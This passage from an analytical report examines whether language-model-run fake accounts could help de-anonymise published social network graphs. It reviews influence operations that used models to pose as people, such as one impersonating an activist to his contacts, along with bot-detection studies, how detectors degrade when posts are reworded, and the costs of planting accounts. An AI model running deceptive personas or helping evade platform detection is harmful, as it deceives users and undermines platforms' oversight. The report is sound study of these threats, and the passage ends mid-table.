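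The accounts had an average of 74 followers each, about 14 of which belonged to the botnet. The other 60 could be real people who followed back, but their identity is unknown. Most of the accounts were also more than seven years old and may have gained followers long before ChatGPT existed. Each account followed about 127 others outside the botnet, so even if every outside follower was a real person returning a follow, fewer than half of those follows were returned. The accounts did reply to outsiders, but any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have a reply between them as two members of a comparison group of users who had discussed AI. Replies between the botnet and that group were extremely rare.

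Companies that develop language models have since reported many more cases, which they can find because operators send their instructions through the companies' systems. According to Candid.Technology, the operators of one network that Anthropic shut down in 2025 kept a record of each persona's traits and past exchanges, and told the accounts to respond with humour if anyone called them bots. At least four campaigns used that network.

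Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations that used its model, Claude. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites, each paired with an account on X, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on them. Real readers hardly reacted, and the paired accounts' followers included fake personas. In Kenya, one person used Claude to turn topics, talking points and hashtags into batches of exactly 50 posts, which reached no real people as far as Anthropic could tell. The operations with the widest genuine reach distributed their material through state radio and television, which didn't require fake accounts.

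OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similar results for two campaigns that probably originated in China. People used ChatGPT to generate short comments and images, which accounts on X then posted. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI found that one group of connected accounts, which had all quoted the same post, had few or no followers.

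In most of these cases, the model wrote the text, while people chose the subject and position and often approved the result. The cases therefore show that better text alone did not attract an audience, but they don't show what an account could do if a model also decided whom to approach and how to respond. They also include only operations that companies caught and reported. An operator who ran a model on private hardware, with seven accounts that behaved like ordinary forum members, would be unlikely to appear in these reports.

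### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reprints most of a New York Times investigation from September 2026. According to US officials and security researchers, state-backed groups in Iran and China and two private companies in Israel built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages with very little human involvement. The same sources called the campaigns crude, but nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans.

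That figure looks like the best evidence so far that real people link to model-run accounts, but Meta's description of what appears to be the same network weakens it. Meta removed 35 accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), and the accounts with the roughly 79,400 followers posted memes. The operators used AI for some of the content. They also wrote to prominent political figures and news outlets to propose working together, without success.

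A de-anonymiser has a list of particular people to identify, so the failed approaches are more informative than the followers, who are whoever enjoys the meme account's jokes. Still, politicians and editors receive a lot of unwanted mail and may be harder to win over than most targets. Declining a collaboration is also different from declining a follow.

The two descriptions of the Iranian network also differ on how much the humans did. Anonymous officials described agents that handled every stage, while Meta described operators who used AI as one of their tools. Meta wrote in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which accompanied the network's removal, that it had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale.

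A similar disagreement concerns IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts to comment on the coming Israeli election. A co-founder said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had given these to agents for defensive research, not an influence campaign. He added that the agents wrote comments to attract engagement but were not very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation. If he is right, the agents did not open the accounts themselves, and they got little response even from people already arguing about politics.

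### What kind of account people follow

Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some way, and their follower counts varied greatly. The table shows the number of accounts that followed at least one of a network's Instagram accounts, divided by the number of Instagram accounts that Meta removed. The figures for the first network come from Axios.

| Origin and audience | What the accounts posed as | Instagram accounts | Followers | Followers per account |
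|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, for the US | Meme pages, ordinary Americans | 31 | 79,400 | 2,600 |
| Russia, for Armenia and its diaspora | Local media brands, young expatriates | 13 | 10,400 | 800 |
| Iran, for African countries | Activists, nurses, researchers | 11 | 4,200 | 380 |
| Israel, for paying clients | News brands, religious groups, activists | 1,044 | 248,000 | 240 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, for Western countries and others | Local news sites and their journalists | 16 | 500 | 31 |
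| Russia, for Western countries | Analysts, investigative journalists | 8 | 200 | 25 |

The Russian analysts in the last row had the most elaborate personas, with AI-generated portraits, biographies, research articles and videos in which the same invented people spoke to the camera. They attracted 25 followers each. The Iranian activists in the third row attracted more, with pictures of real local people and posts in existing activist groups. The quality of the disguise did not determine how many people followed, though six networks are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differed in subject, age and advertising budget.

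The average for the Israeli network covers accounts with different roles, in an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". Large clusters of automated accounts used AI to write fitting comments to the network's own main accounts, to make them look popular. Much of the AI-written conversation was therefore with other parts of the same operation. Meta does not report how many of any network's followers were real people, or how many users became friends with the fake Facebook profiles. The number of friendships would be the closest equivalent to the 2011 acceptance rates.

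On a network of one-way follows, even 25 outside followers per account would be more than enough to evade the check Narayanan and Shmatikov proposed. But scripted accounts with a few follow-backs would evade it too, so a language model adds little here. Where only mutual links count, these followers would help only if they included the targets.

### Passing as human

Models appeared to do much better in an undisclosed experiment on Reddit. Over several months up to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 model-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers read each comment before posting it, but did not tell users or moderators about the experiment. In a draft of their results, they reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that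 no user had said they suspected AI. They abandoned their plans to publish after the moderators exposed the experiment and users protested.

These accounts passed as human and persuaded people in a place where users had asked for arguments and were ready to answer them. Users' replies would count as links back to the accounts in a graph of who replied to whom. The experiment did not measure whether anyone wanted to stay in touch.

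Controlled studies confirm that people are bad at recognising such accounts. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants read a discussion and marked the posts they believed bots had written. They were right 42% of the time, although they knew bots were present, and mistook bots for humans in 49% of cases. Newer models probably write more convincingly than those of 2024.

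A more recent study, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026), analysed a five-day experiment in which people could interact with the bots on a private platform built to resemble a social network. The platform had 305 accounts, 80 of them bots, and 86 of the 225 recruits took part in its activity. Each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected and could earn a bonus for being right. Men and women both scored about 0.45 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of bots that were found. If the score covers all 305 accounts, reporting every account would have scored 0.42.

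Native English speakers did better than non-native speakers, averaging 0.52 against 0.15, perhaps because the bots discussed American politics. Participants aged 35 or over also did better than younger ones, scoring 0.57 against 0.34. However, the experiment tested adaptive behaviour more than fluent writing. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to choose when to post, follow, like or stay silent. The study does not establish that a language model wrote their posts.

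These results do not show that people will readily accept and link back to model-run accounts. People were already poor at spotting bots before language models. La Gatta and colleagues cite earlier studies of bots with fixed behaviour, in which usually fewer than half of the accounts people reported were bots. If scripted accounts already passed as human most of the time, a model has less room to improve on them.

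On Renren, users turned down about a fifth of the requests even from genuine accounts, and presumably many of those requests came from people they knew. An account that passes perfectly for a human stranger would probably still be treated as a stranger. None of these studies measured how often people accept a genuine stranger who writes them a thoughtful message, which would be a useful benchmark.

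### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) makes a much more alarming forecast. It warns of "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying their tone, and adapt to the people they meet. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Its agents could map a social network, find vulnerable communities and enter them with tailored appeals that win followers. Because the agents can run continuously, they could stay for long periods and slowly become part of the community.

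The article is about democracy and does not discuss published graphs, but the abilities it describes are nearly the ones a de-anonymiser lacks. Accounts that won followers in a chosen community would get the links back, and if they stayed for months they would still be there when the publisher copied the network.

Parts of the forecast have already come true. The campaigns of 2026 ran on several platforms, reportedly with little supervision. Anthropic also describes an operation in which Claude used memory and imitation to hold personal conversations. Operators whom the company links to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to a model.

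This is the clearest case of a model keeping up conversations with specific people who had reason to be careful. But the contacts already knew the activist, or thought they did, so the impostor could rely on his existing relationships, whereas an invented stranger would have had to earn their trust. People also supervised the operation closely, and a committee approved material.

The prediction that agents will win followers in the communities they enter matters most here, but it is the least supported part of the forecast. Schroeder and colleagues cite only a simulation study by Truong and colleagues, which can't show how often real people will accept an artificial contact. They call the harms conditional and note that Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they expect AI to remove the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns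 back. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether the newer campaigns sway public opinion remains an open question.

The poor results of the influence campaigns don't refute the forecast either. A propagandist needs thousands of people to notice an account, but a de-anonymiser with seven accounts may need only 70 people to accept them, and would prefer that nobody else notice. An account that spends a year kindly answering questions in a patients' forum might fail as propaganda and still be accepted by most of the members. None of the published cases resembles this, so they provide little evidence for or against the forecast.

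Even a moderate rise in the acceptance rate would help the attacker. If three planted accounts each approach the same 70 people, and each decision is independent, raising the rate from the 19.3% of 2011 to 30% would increase the number who accept at least one request from about 33 to 46. But even scripted accounts were accepted 80% of the time when they had many mutual friends with the target, so mutual friends may matter more than anything an account writes to the target. A model might then be most useful for befriending the people around a target, who are more numerous and whom the attacker can choose for their openness to requests. This inference rests on how Facebook users behaved 15 years ago, and people who now expect to meet bots online may have become more careful.

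## Do detection systems catch accounts run by language models?

A link from a target helps the attacker only if the planted account is still open when the publisher copies the network. That depends largely on the platform's detection systems, which can use five kinds of evidence. A language model gives the attacker much more control over some kinds than over others.

| Evidence | What a language model can change | What it leaves as it was |
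|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording, tone, variety, relevance to the conversation | Very little |
| Profile | Name, biography, stated interests | Opening date, past activity, followers gained so far |
| Timing | When to post and whom to answer | How the software types, scrolls and clicks |
| Links | Whom to approach, and perhaps how many accept | The links that the attack itself requires |
| Device, network and phone records | Nothing | The computer, connection and phone number behind the account |

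*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared text with account history on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled, 1,045 of them as bots. A detector that used only history (mainly the account's age, its followers and how complete its profile was) ranked a random bot as more suspicious than a random human 97.7% of the time. A detector that used only text did so 83.0% of the time. Adding text to history raised the rate only from 97.7% to 98.1%.

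Katyal then rewrote the bots' posts so that they had about as many links, hashtags and capital letters as human ones. On the accounts set aside for this test, the text detector's figure fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. When Katyal replaced the text measurements with values typical of humans, the figure fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. The history detector does not use the text of posts, so its figure did not change.

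The test probably exaggerates the difference. The text detector had only a biography and one post per account, and it measured simple things such as length and the number of links. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to well-known people and organisations. The history detector may therefore have learned partly to tell celebrities from bots. Ordinary new users, like bots, have no badge and few followers. The data also date from 2017 and 2018, and no language model wrote any of the posts.

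Account history is also weak evidence against a patient operator. Katyal acknowledges that an account built up over years, or bought old, would defeat these measurements. Waiting is easier for someone who needs only seven accounts than for a spammer who needs thousands. A language model can't age an account any faster than a script can, but it could fill the years with more believable activity.

### Detectors tested on model-written accounts

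*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of the same name on bots that used language models. One test set contained the 1,140 cryptocurrency accounts that Yang and Menczer had found on Twitter in 2023 and the same number of human accounts. The other, BotSim-24, contained 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 humans. The detector combines profile data, the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. It classified 98.5% of the accounts correctly in the first set and 97.5% in the second.

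The researchers also ran the detector with each kind of data alone.

| Data used | Accuracy on the cryptocurrency botnet | Accuracy on the simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full TRACE-Bot system on one dataset and better on the other, so TRACE-Bot caught model-run accounts mostly without examining what the model had posted. Part of its success may also come from the makeup of the first dataset. The bots date from 2023, while the humans come from older collections, most of them labelled 2017 to 2019, so a detector could do well by recognising which collection a profile came from. The botnet was also carelessly run, since some of its accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals.

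Existing detectors had much more trouble with the simulated bots. Of the 13 detectors and variants the researchers tested for comparison, one reached 97.0%, none of the others exceeded 85%, and three did no better than chance. New training data may close some of this gap. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, added model-written posts to a detector's training data and found that it then worked better on communities and datasets outside that data.

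A platform can also use language models as detectors. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, gave three small open models the profiles and posts of 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, and prompted them to classify each account in one word. One model classified nearly every account as human. The other two averaged 90.0% accuracy, but only 72.5% after one of the three models had reworded the bots' posts. When the researchers repeated the test without rewording about six months later, the two models' accuracy fell from 90.8% to 84.9% and from 89.3% to 79.5%.

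Their remedy, LSABRE, uses several models to check whether someone has tampered with an account's text, and gives the detector extra instructions if so. This brought accuracy under attack back up to 86.2%. That figure may not hold against more elaborate rewriting, because the work on defending against rewritten posts concentrated on the simplest kind, even though the paper's abstract mentions strong adaptive attacks. LSABRE also flagged 13.0% of real users. Orenstein and Birman call this low enough for industrial use, which is hard to accept for a network with millions of members.

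Messages that look innocent individually may still form a pattern. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, mixed GPT-written messages into real posts, scored every message with a text detector, and then looked for concentrations by user, period and topic. The method recovered the artificial campaigns. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. It would probably find little in accounts planted for re-identification, because they have nothing to promote. For example, seven accounts that talk about medication in a patients' forum share a topic with everyone else there. This is an inference, because Grimme looked for campaigns.

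### How an agent handles a web page

An agent that works through a web browser leaves traces in how it types and moves the pointer, regardless of what it writes. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded every keystroke, scroll and pointer movement. Seven AI browsing agents and 56 students used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The students' pointers travelled across the screen, while the agents' jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents pasted whole passages, and the agents that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys.

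A classifier using this behaviour distinguished the seven agents from one another and from the students almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. Technical details of the browser and computer alone gave only 0.82. On a task missing from the training data, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding the technical details kept it above 0.93. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers this score, so the fall doesn't show how many students the classifier would have flagged.

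None of the agents was trying to hide, and the researchers expect later ones to imitate people more closely. Even against these agents, Cloudflare's free bot protection, which is already in use, did much worse than the researchers' own defence. It fully blocked only one of the seven, probably because that agent identifies itself.

Such traces can also reveal which model produced them. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same browsing software and sent them to Wikipedia and Amazon. A classifier that used their clicks, scrolls and pauses identified the most recognisable model with an F1 score of 0.96 and the least recognisable with 0.45. Random delays worsened the classifier's performance until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. It also failed almost completely on different browsing software, though training on both kinds restored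 most of its performance. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) extends this kind of identification to the timing of an agent's network traffic and the technical details of its connections.

Accounts that share a model and browsing software might therefore resemble one another in ways that their invented personalities don't hide. This too is an inference, and the resemblance would be weak evidence of a common operator, because unconnected people use the same popular agents. A person who posts the model's replies by hand avoids these traces, as the Zurich researchers did when they reviewed each comment before it appeared on Reddit. But the attacker then has to do much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

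### What platforms disclose

None of these studies tested a social network's own detector, and the figures that platforms publish don't show how well those detectors work. Facebook's estimate that fakes made up about 5% of its monthly users in 2019 gives some idea of how many it missed, but doesn't separate scripted accounts from any that used a model. Meta's 2026 report counts the accounts in each influence network the company removed, but those counts leave out any networks it didn't find.

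Reddit was not aware of the Zurich experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The company then banned all the accounts involved and promised to keep improving its detection of inauthentic content. Its systems may have caught some of the accounts earlier without realising they belonged to an experiment. Even so, the company did not find the people behind the accounts during months of model-written comments.

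### Bots with human-like links

Simulated bots that use language models have tended to link to one another unnaturally. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three earlier simulated botnets and found that fewer than 2% of account pairs were connected by any chain of follows. On Facebook, about 92% of pairs are within five steps of each other. Detectors that consider an account's neighbours as well as its own data can exploit this difference.

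The researchers trained bots to form more human-like links, in a system they call GraphMind. One graph detector was 61.9% accurate on these bots, compared with 72.7% and 80.5% on two of the earlier botnets. Half of the accounts in the test were bots, so guessing would have scored 50%. Four other graph detectors scored between 70.7% and 76.8% on GraphMind, and the best of these did better on it than on two of the three earlier botnets.

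The test used 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, and the bots' network was simulated. The detectors were trained on an older Twitter dataset that contained no bots like these, so retraining might recover some of the lost performance. The detectors also lacked the device and network records that a platform would have.

The result is even less informative about planted accounts, because GraphMind arranged the links between a thousand bots. Bu and colleagues note that such a botnet often remains isolated from the wider network, even if its internal links look natural. Planted accounts link far more to real users than to one another, so a detector that classifies accounts by their neighbours would find mostly real people around them, whether a script or a language model made the contacts.

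### Looking for seven accounts among millions

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of real users. On a network of 4.4 million, the size of LiveJournal in the original simulation, it would flag about 44,000 real people while looking for seven planted accounts. Even if it caught all seven, only about one in 6,300 flagged accounts would be a planted one. The detectors in the studies above had higher error rates than that. (The rates for TRACE-Bot follow from its published precision and recall, if each test contained as many humans as bots.)

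| Detector | Real users wrongly flagged | Equivalent among 4.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 1% | 44,000 |
| TRACE-Bot on the cryptocurrency botnet | 1.8% | 77,000 |
| Account history only | 3.4% | 148,000 |
| TRACE-Bot on the simulated bots | 4.5% | 198,000 |
| LSABRE under attack | 13.0% | 573,000 |

For half of the flagged accounts to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag only seven people, or about one in 630,000. No test in the table could measure a rate that low, because the largest included 1,000 humans.

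Combining different kinds of evidence would help. If a second check also had an error rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first's, only 440 of the 44,000 people would fail both. In practice the errors overlap. For example, a detector based on profile data and one based on links are both likely to flag someone who joined last week and has three contacts.

The attacker is less safe than this arithmetic suggests, because a platform searches for all fake accounts, not just the attacker's seven. If 5% of the 4.4 million accounts were fake, as on Facebook in 2019, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of real users would flag 198,000 fakes and about 42,000 real people. Many platforms would act on a list that is more than four-fifths correct, at least by asking everyone on it for further proof of identity. The planted accounts could be on that list even if nobody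 suspected a plan to re-identify people.

The attacker also needs all the accounts to survive, or must plan for losses by marking fewer people. If a detector catches each account independently with probability one half, all seven escape less than 1% of the time. Even a mediocre detector would therefore usually stop an attack that needs all seven, provided that somebody acts on its results.

The publisher can exclude flagged users more easily than the platform can. Leaving 44,000 flagged users out of the file would remove 1% of the users and, if they had an average number of contacts, about 2% of the links. Most research could tolerate that. But detectors like TRACE-Bot need profiles, and a publisher that has only a list of links can't run them.

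### One operator behind all seven

Seven accounts run by one operator may share a device, an internet connection, a phone number or a payment method. A platform that notices this can judge them as a group, which greatly reduces false alarms.

Suppose the platform could sort its 4.4 million users into groups of seven that share some such feature, and investigated only groups with at least three flagged members. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real users, with independent errors, about 21 groups of real people would qualify by chance, compared with 44,000 real people flagged individually. If it caught each planted account with a probability of one half, the planted group would qualify 77% of the time.

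In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. Seven first-year students in one hall of residence share an internet connection, joined the social network in the same week and have few contacts, so a detector may well flag them all by mistake. The platform would also have to find the right groups of accounts, which gets harder if the operator keeps its accounts apart. The calculation shows why a shared feature is useful evidence, but not how often platforms have such evidence.

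The published cases don't settle this either. Facebook apparently did not connect the 102 scripted accounts of 2011. Meta now regularly removes whole networks at once, so it can evidently connect related accounts in at least some cases. But those networks were mostly larger than seven accounts and tried to attract attention.

Using a language model doesn't give the accounts separate devices or phone numbers, and it may give them a shared trait that scripted accounts lack. If one agent program runs all seven accounts, they may handle web pages in the same way. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the instructions for all seven. An operator can avoid this by running an open model privately, but the accounts may still handle web pages alike.

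The attack also links the accounts to each other. Each is connected to about four of the other six on average, so a moderator who suspects one will find most of the group among its contacts.

### Natural links and the planted pattern

Letting a language model choose every link to look natural would interfere with the attack, because the attacker has to decide some of the links in advance. The degree of interference depends on the number of accounts.

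The attack on LiveJournal used seven accounts and relied mainly on each account's number of links to make the pattern unique. A language model could therefore choose whatever links among the seven seemed plausible, and the attacker would probably still find the accounts in the published graph.

The conflict is severe with 48 accounts, which are enough for a mathematical guarantee on a network of LiveJournal's size. The coin tosses link each account to about 24 of the others, and few groups of 48 acquaintances are so densely linked. The attacker could make the pattern look more natural by linking each pair outside the chain with a probability of 10% instead of 50%. Most pairs would then have no link, as among ordinary users, but a coincidental match would become much more likely. In the worst case, a pair of real users would match the plan 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the attacker would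 need 294 accounts by the same simple calculation that gave 48.

Links to outsiders cause a different problem, especially in the small private communities where re-identification does the most harm. If each of the seven accounts befriended 40 random members of a 1,000-member forum, about 31 members would be linked to X1 and to no other planted account, so the fingerprint {X1} would not single out a target. Any given two-account fingerprint would match about one member by chance. In a real forum the overlap would probably be greater, because sociable members befriend many newcomers.

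The attacker can forbid the model to make links that duplicate a target's fingerprint, as Backstrom and colleagues did. But in a graph of messages, other members also create links by writing to the accounts, and a model that converses well will receive more messages. The attacker would notice these links and could respond by connecting another planted account to the target. Fingerprints of three accounts are much safer, since only about one in 20 would be duplicated by accident in this example. On a network with mutual links, however, the target must accept links from three strangers instead of one.

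## What would the attack cost, and are there cheaper routes to the same information?

The attacker has to register the accounts, keep them active until the release, replace any that the platform removes, and search the published file. The total cost is

C = kv + kTu + kTq(v + w) + A.

In this formula, k is the number of planted accounts, v is the cost of registering one, and u is the cost of keeping one active for a month. T is the number of months until the release, or the last release if there are several. The platform removes a share q of the accounts each month, so the attacker has to replace about kTq of them. Each replacement costs v, plus w for winning back the lost account's contacts. A is the cost of the analysis.

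The cost per person identified is C/(PN), where C is the cost of the attack, P is the probability that it works, and N is the number of people it identifies if it works. A language model could reduce this cost by lowering C or by raising P or N.

### The price of a verification

Most large platforms text a code to the phone of anyone who opens an account, and a market now supplies these codes for fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. A program collects prices and stock levels from five of these (four, according to the university's announcement). The index averages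 the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock.

The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. Telegram and WhatsApp cost much more, at $0.89 and $1.02. Prices also varied by country, from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, with the UK at $0.10, the US at $0.26 and Australia at $3.24.

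Seven accounts at 10 cents each cost 70 cents, but some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. At 21%, each working account takes nearly five attempts on average, which raises the cost of seven to $3.33. Even at the Japanese average price and the same failure rate, seven accounts would cost about $164, so language models can save very little here.

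These prices cover a code for a new account, without the history that makes an account look genuine to a detector. They are also of little use for estimating costs on the small networks where re-identification does the most harm. A patients' forum may require only an e-mail address, in which case v is close to zero. A company's internal network admits only employees, so an outsider can't get in by buying a code.

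### Measures that raise the price

The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Its researchers argue that regulating SIM cards elsewhere could discourage online manipulation.

Several countries have recently tightened their rules. India began enforcing a limit of nine mobile connections per person, or six in some regions, in August 2026 and told operators to introduce real-time checks by 30 November (Kapoor, 2026, *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties. Sellers had suspended Russian verifications by September 2025, but those operating from Russia still offered them for other countries.

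The UK has banned SIM farms, which a government consultation defined as devices for more than four SIM cards. The ban is part of an act that received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Anyone who possesses or supplies a SIM farm without a legitimate reason now risks a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales and £5,000 in the rest of the UK. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), a press release that marked the start of the ban in November, quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts" with minimal effort.

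These measures mainly affect people who need huge numbers of accounts. If they raised the price of a verification everywhere from 10 cents to $4.93, the price in Japan, 7,000 accounts would cost about $34,500 instead of $700, which might ruin a spammer who earns a few cents per account. Seven accounts would cost about $35 instead of 70 cents. India's limit of nine connections would also still allow seven accounts.

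Platforms could obstruct a small attack much more by checking identity documents and allowing each person only one account. The attacker would then need seven people, or seven stolen or forged identities, and would run a greater risk of exposure. The checks would also burden honest users, since many members of a patients' forum wouldn't want to hand over a passport.

### A year of upkeep

Maintaining an account can cost far more than registering it, depending on who or what runs it. The comparison below assumes that each account visits once a day, reads a few pages and perhaps writes a reply.

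The cost estimate assumes that a person spends ten minutes a day on each account at $15 an hour. It assumes that a language model takes 20 steps a day per account, each time reading 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) of page content and instructions and producing 500. Over a year, that is 73 million tokens in and 3.65 million out. All these quantities are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured what running such an account takes.

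The model prices are published figures. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the company's GPT-5.6 prices from August 2026. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists prices for a Chinese competitor's model.

| Who or what runs the account | Price per million tokens, in and out | Cost per account per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 and $0.60 | $13 |
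| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 and $1.20 | $19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 and $12 | $190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 and $20 | $365 |
| A person | | $913 |

On these assumptions, the cheaper models cost at most about a fiftieth as much as a person. Until the end of July 2026, Luna was five times as expensive as it is now, so the same year of activity would have cost $95. Operators can also run some models on their own hardware, such as DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash, which is free to download, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

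Paying somebody to spend half an hour a week reading what the seven accounts had written would add $390 a year at the same wage, nearly three times the cost of running all seven on Luna. An operator who skipped this check would save that money but might miss mistakes like the standard refusals that gave away the cryptocurrency botnet of 2023.

Scripted accounts are cheaper to maintain than model-run ones, because posting from a prepared list costs almost nothing once someone has written the script. A model therefore saves money only compared with a human operator.

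### Seven accounts for a year

The next table applies the formula to seven accounts and a single release after a year. It assumes that the platform removes 11% of the accounts each month, the rate at which Facebook blocked scripted accounts in the 2011 experiment, so the attacker has to replace about nine over the year. It also assumes that winning back a lost account's contacts takes as much work as an extra month of upkeep, and that the analysis takes a programmer 20 hours at $50 an hour. The table excludes the cost of devices, internet connections and writing the script or agent software.

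| | Script | Small model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Upkeep | about $0 | $133 | $6,388 |
| Replacement | $1 | $16 | $704 |
| Analysis | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $1,002 | $1,149 | $8,092 |

The model-run attack costs about 15% more than the scripted one, so it has to identify at least 15% more people on average to be worth the extra expense. This is a modest requirement, because the rise in acceptance from 19.3% to 30% imagined earlier would give 39% more targets a link to at least one of three planted accounts. But no experiment has shown that a model would produce this rise, and a higher acceptance rate would make no difference where one-way contact is enough.

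A coding agent could reduce the cost of the analysis, perhaps to an hour of the programmer's time, which would help both kinds of attacker equally. The scripted attack would then cost about $52 and the model-run one about $199, so the model would have to identify almost four times as many people to match the scripted attack's cost per person. An attacker who really wants the information may still pay the extra $147 for a slightly better chance of success.

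A model could also raise P by making accounts last longer. If it halved the monthly loss rate, the attacker would replace only four or five accounts instead of nine. Even then, the probability that all seven original accounts last the year would be below 1%, so the attacker would still need replacements or fingerprints that work even when some accounts are lost.

### Thousands of accounts and repeated releases

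The formula gives the following totals for other sizes and durations, if the analysis always costs $1,000.

| | Script | Small model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 accounts, one release after a month | $1,001 | $1,013 | $1,592 |
| 7 accounts, one release after a year | $1,002 | $1,149 | $8,092 |
| 7 accounts, yearly releases for five years | $1,005 | $1,743 | $36,456 |
| 7,000 accounts, one release after a year | $2,600 | $150,000 | $7.1 million |

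If the attacker knows the release date, seven accounts need so little upkeep that it hardly matters whether a person or a language model runs them. On a network where one person can create a link without the other's approval, the attacker could open the accounts shortly before the publisher copies the data, send the necessary messages and do nothing more.

One person can manage seven accounts for a year in 70 minutes a day. At that rate, 7,000 accounts would take more than 230 full-time employees (assuming 1,800 hours a year each), any of whom might reveal the attack. An attacker who needs accounts that converse could use a language model instead of these employees. However, the last row probably underestimates the cost of such an attack, because the formula treats every account as independent. A platform that recognised a common operator could remove thousands of accounts in a day.

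Repeated releases can extend the time an attacker has to maintain the planted accounts, and the longer that is, the more a cheap model saves. How long the accounts are needed depends on how the publisher labels users. If each user keeps the same label in every release, as in the graphs that Chen and colleagues studied, an attacker who has found Ben's label once can follow it through all later releases without planted accounts. Long-lived accounts would still help to correct a doubtful match or to reach new members. If the publisher assigns new labels each time, the attacker has to find Ben again in every release. Publishers who don't need to follow individuals over time could therefore make repeated attacks more expensive by changing the labels, although an attacker might still match one release to the next by comparing their links. These are inferences from how the attack works, and no published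 experiment has measured the costs.

### Matching one network against another

An attacker who wants to identify many people doesn't need to plant thousands of accounts if many of the same users appear in a second network that shows their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov's passive attack starts with a few people already identified in both networks, called seeds, and works outwards from them to identify others.

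Suppose the attacker knows which labels belong to Anna and Ben on the six-person forum, and sees on a public professional network that Carla is linked to both. The program gives each remaining label one point for each link to Anna's or Ben's label. It then divides the points by the square root of the label's total number of links, because otherwise popular users would score highest too often. The scores in the original file, without planted accounts, are as follows.

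| Actual owner of the label | Links to Anna or Ben | Total links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
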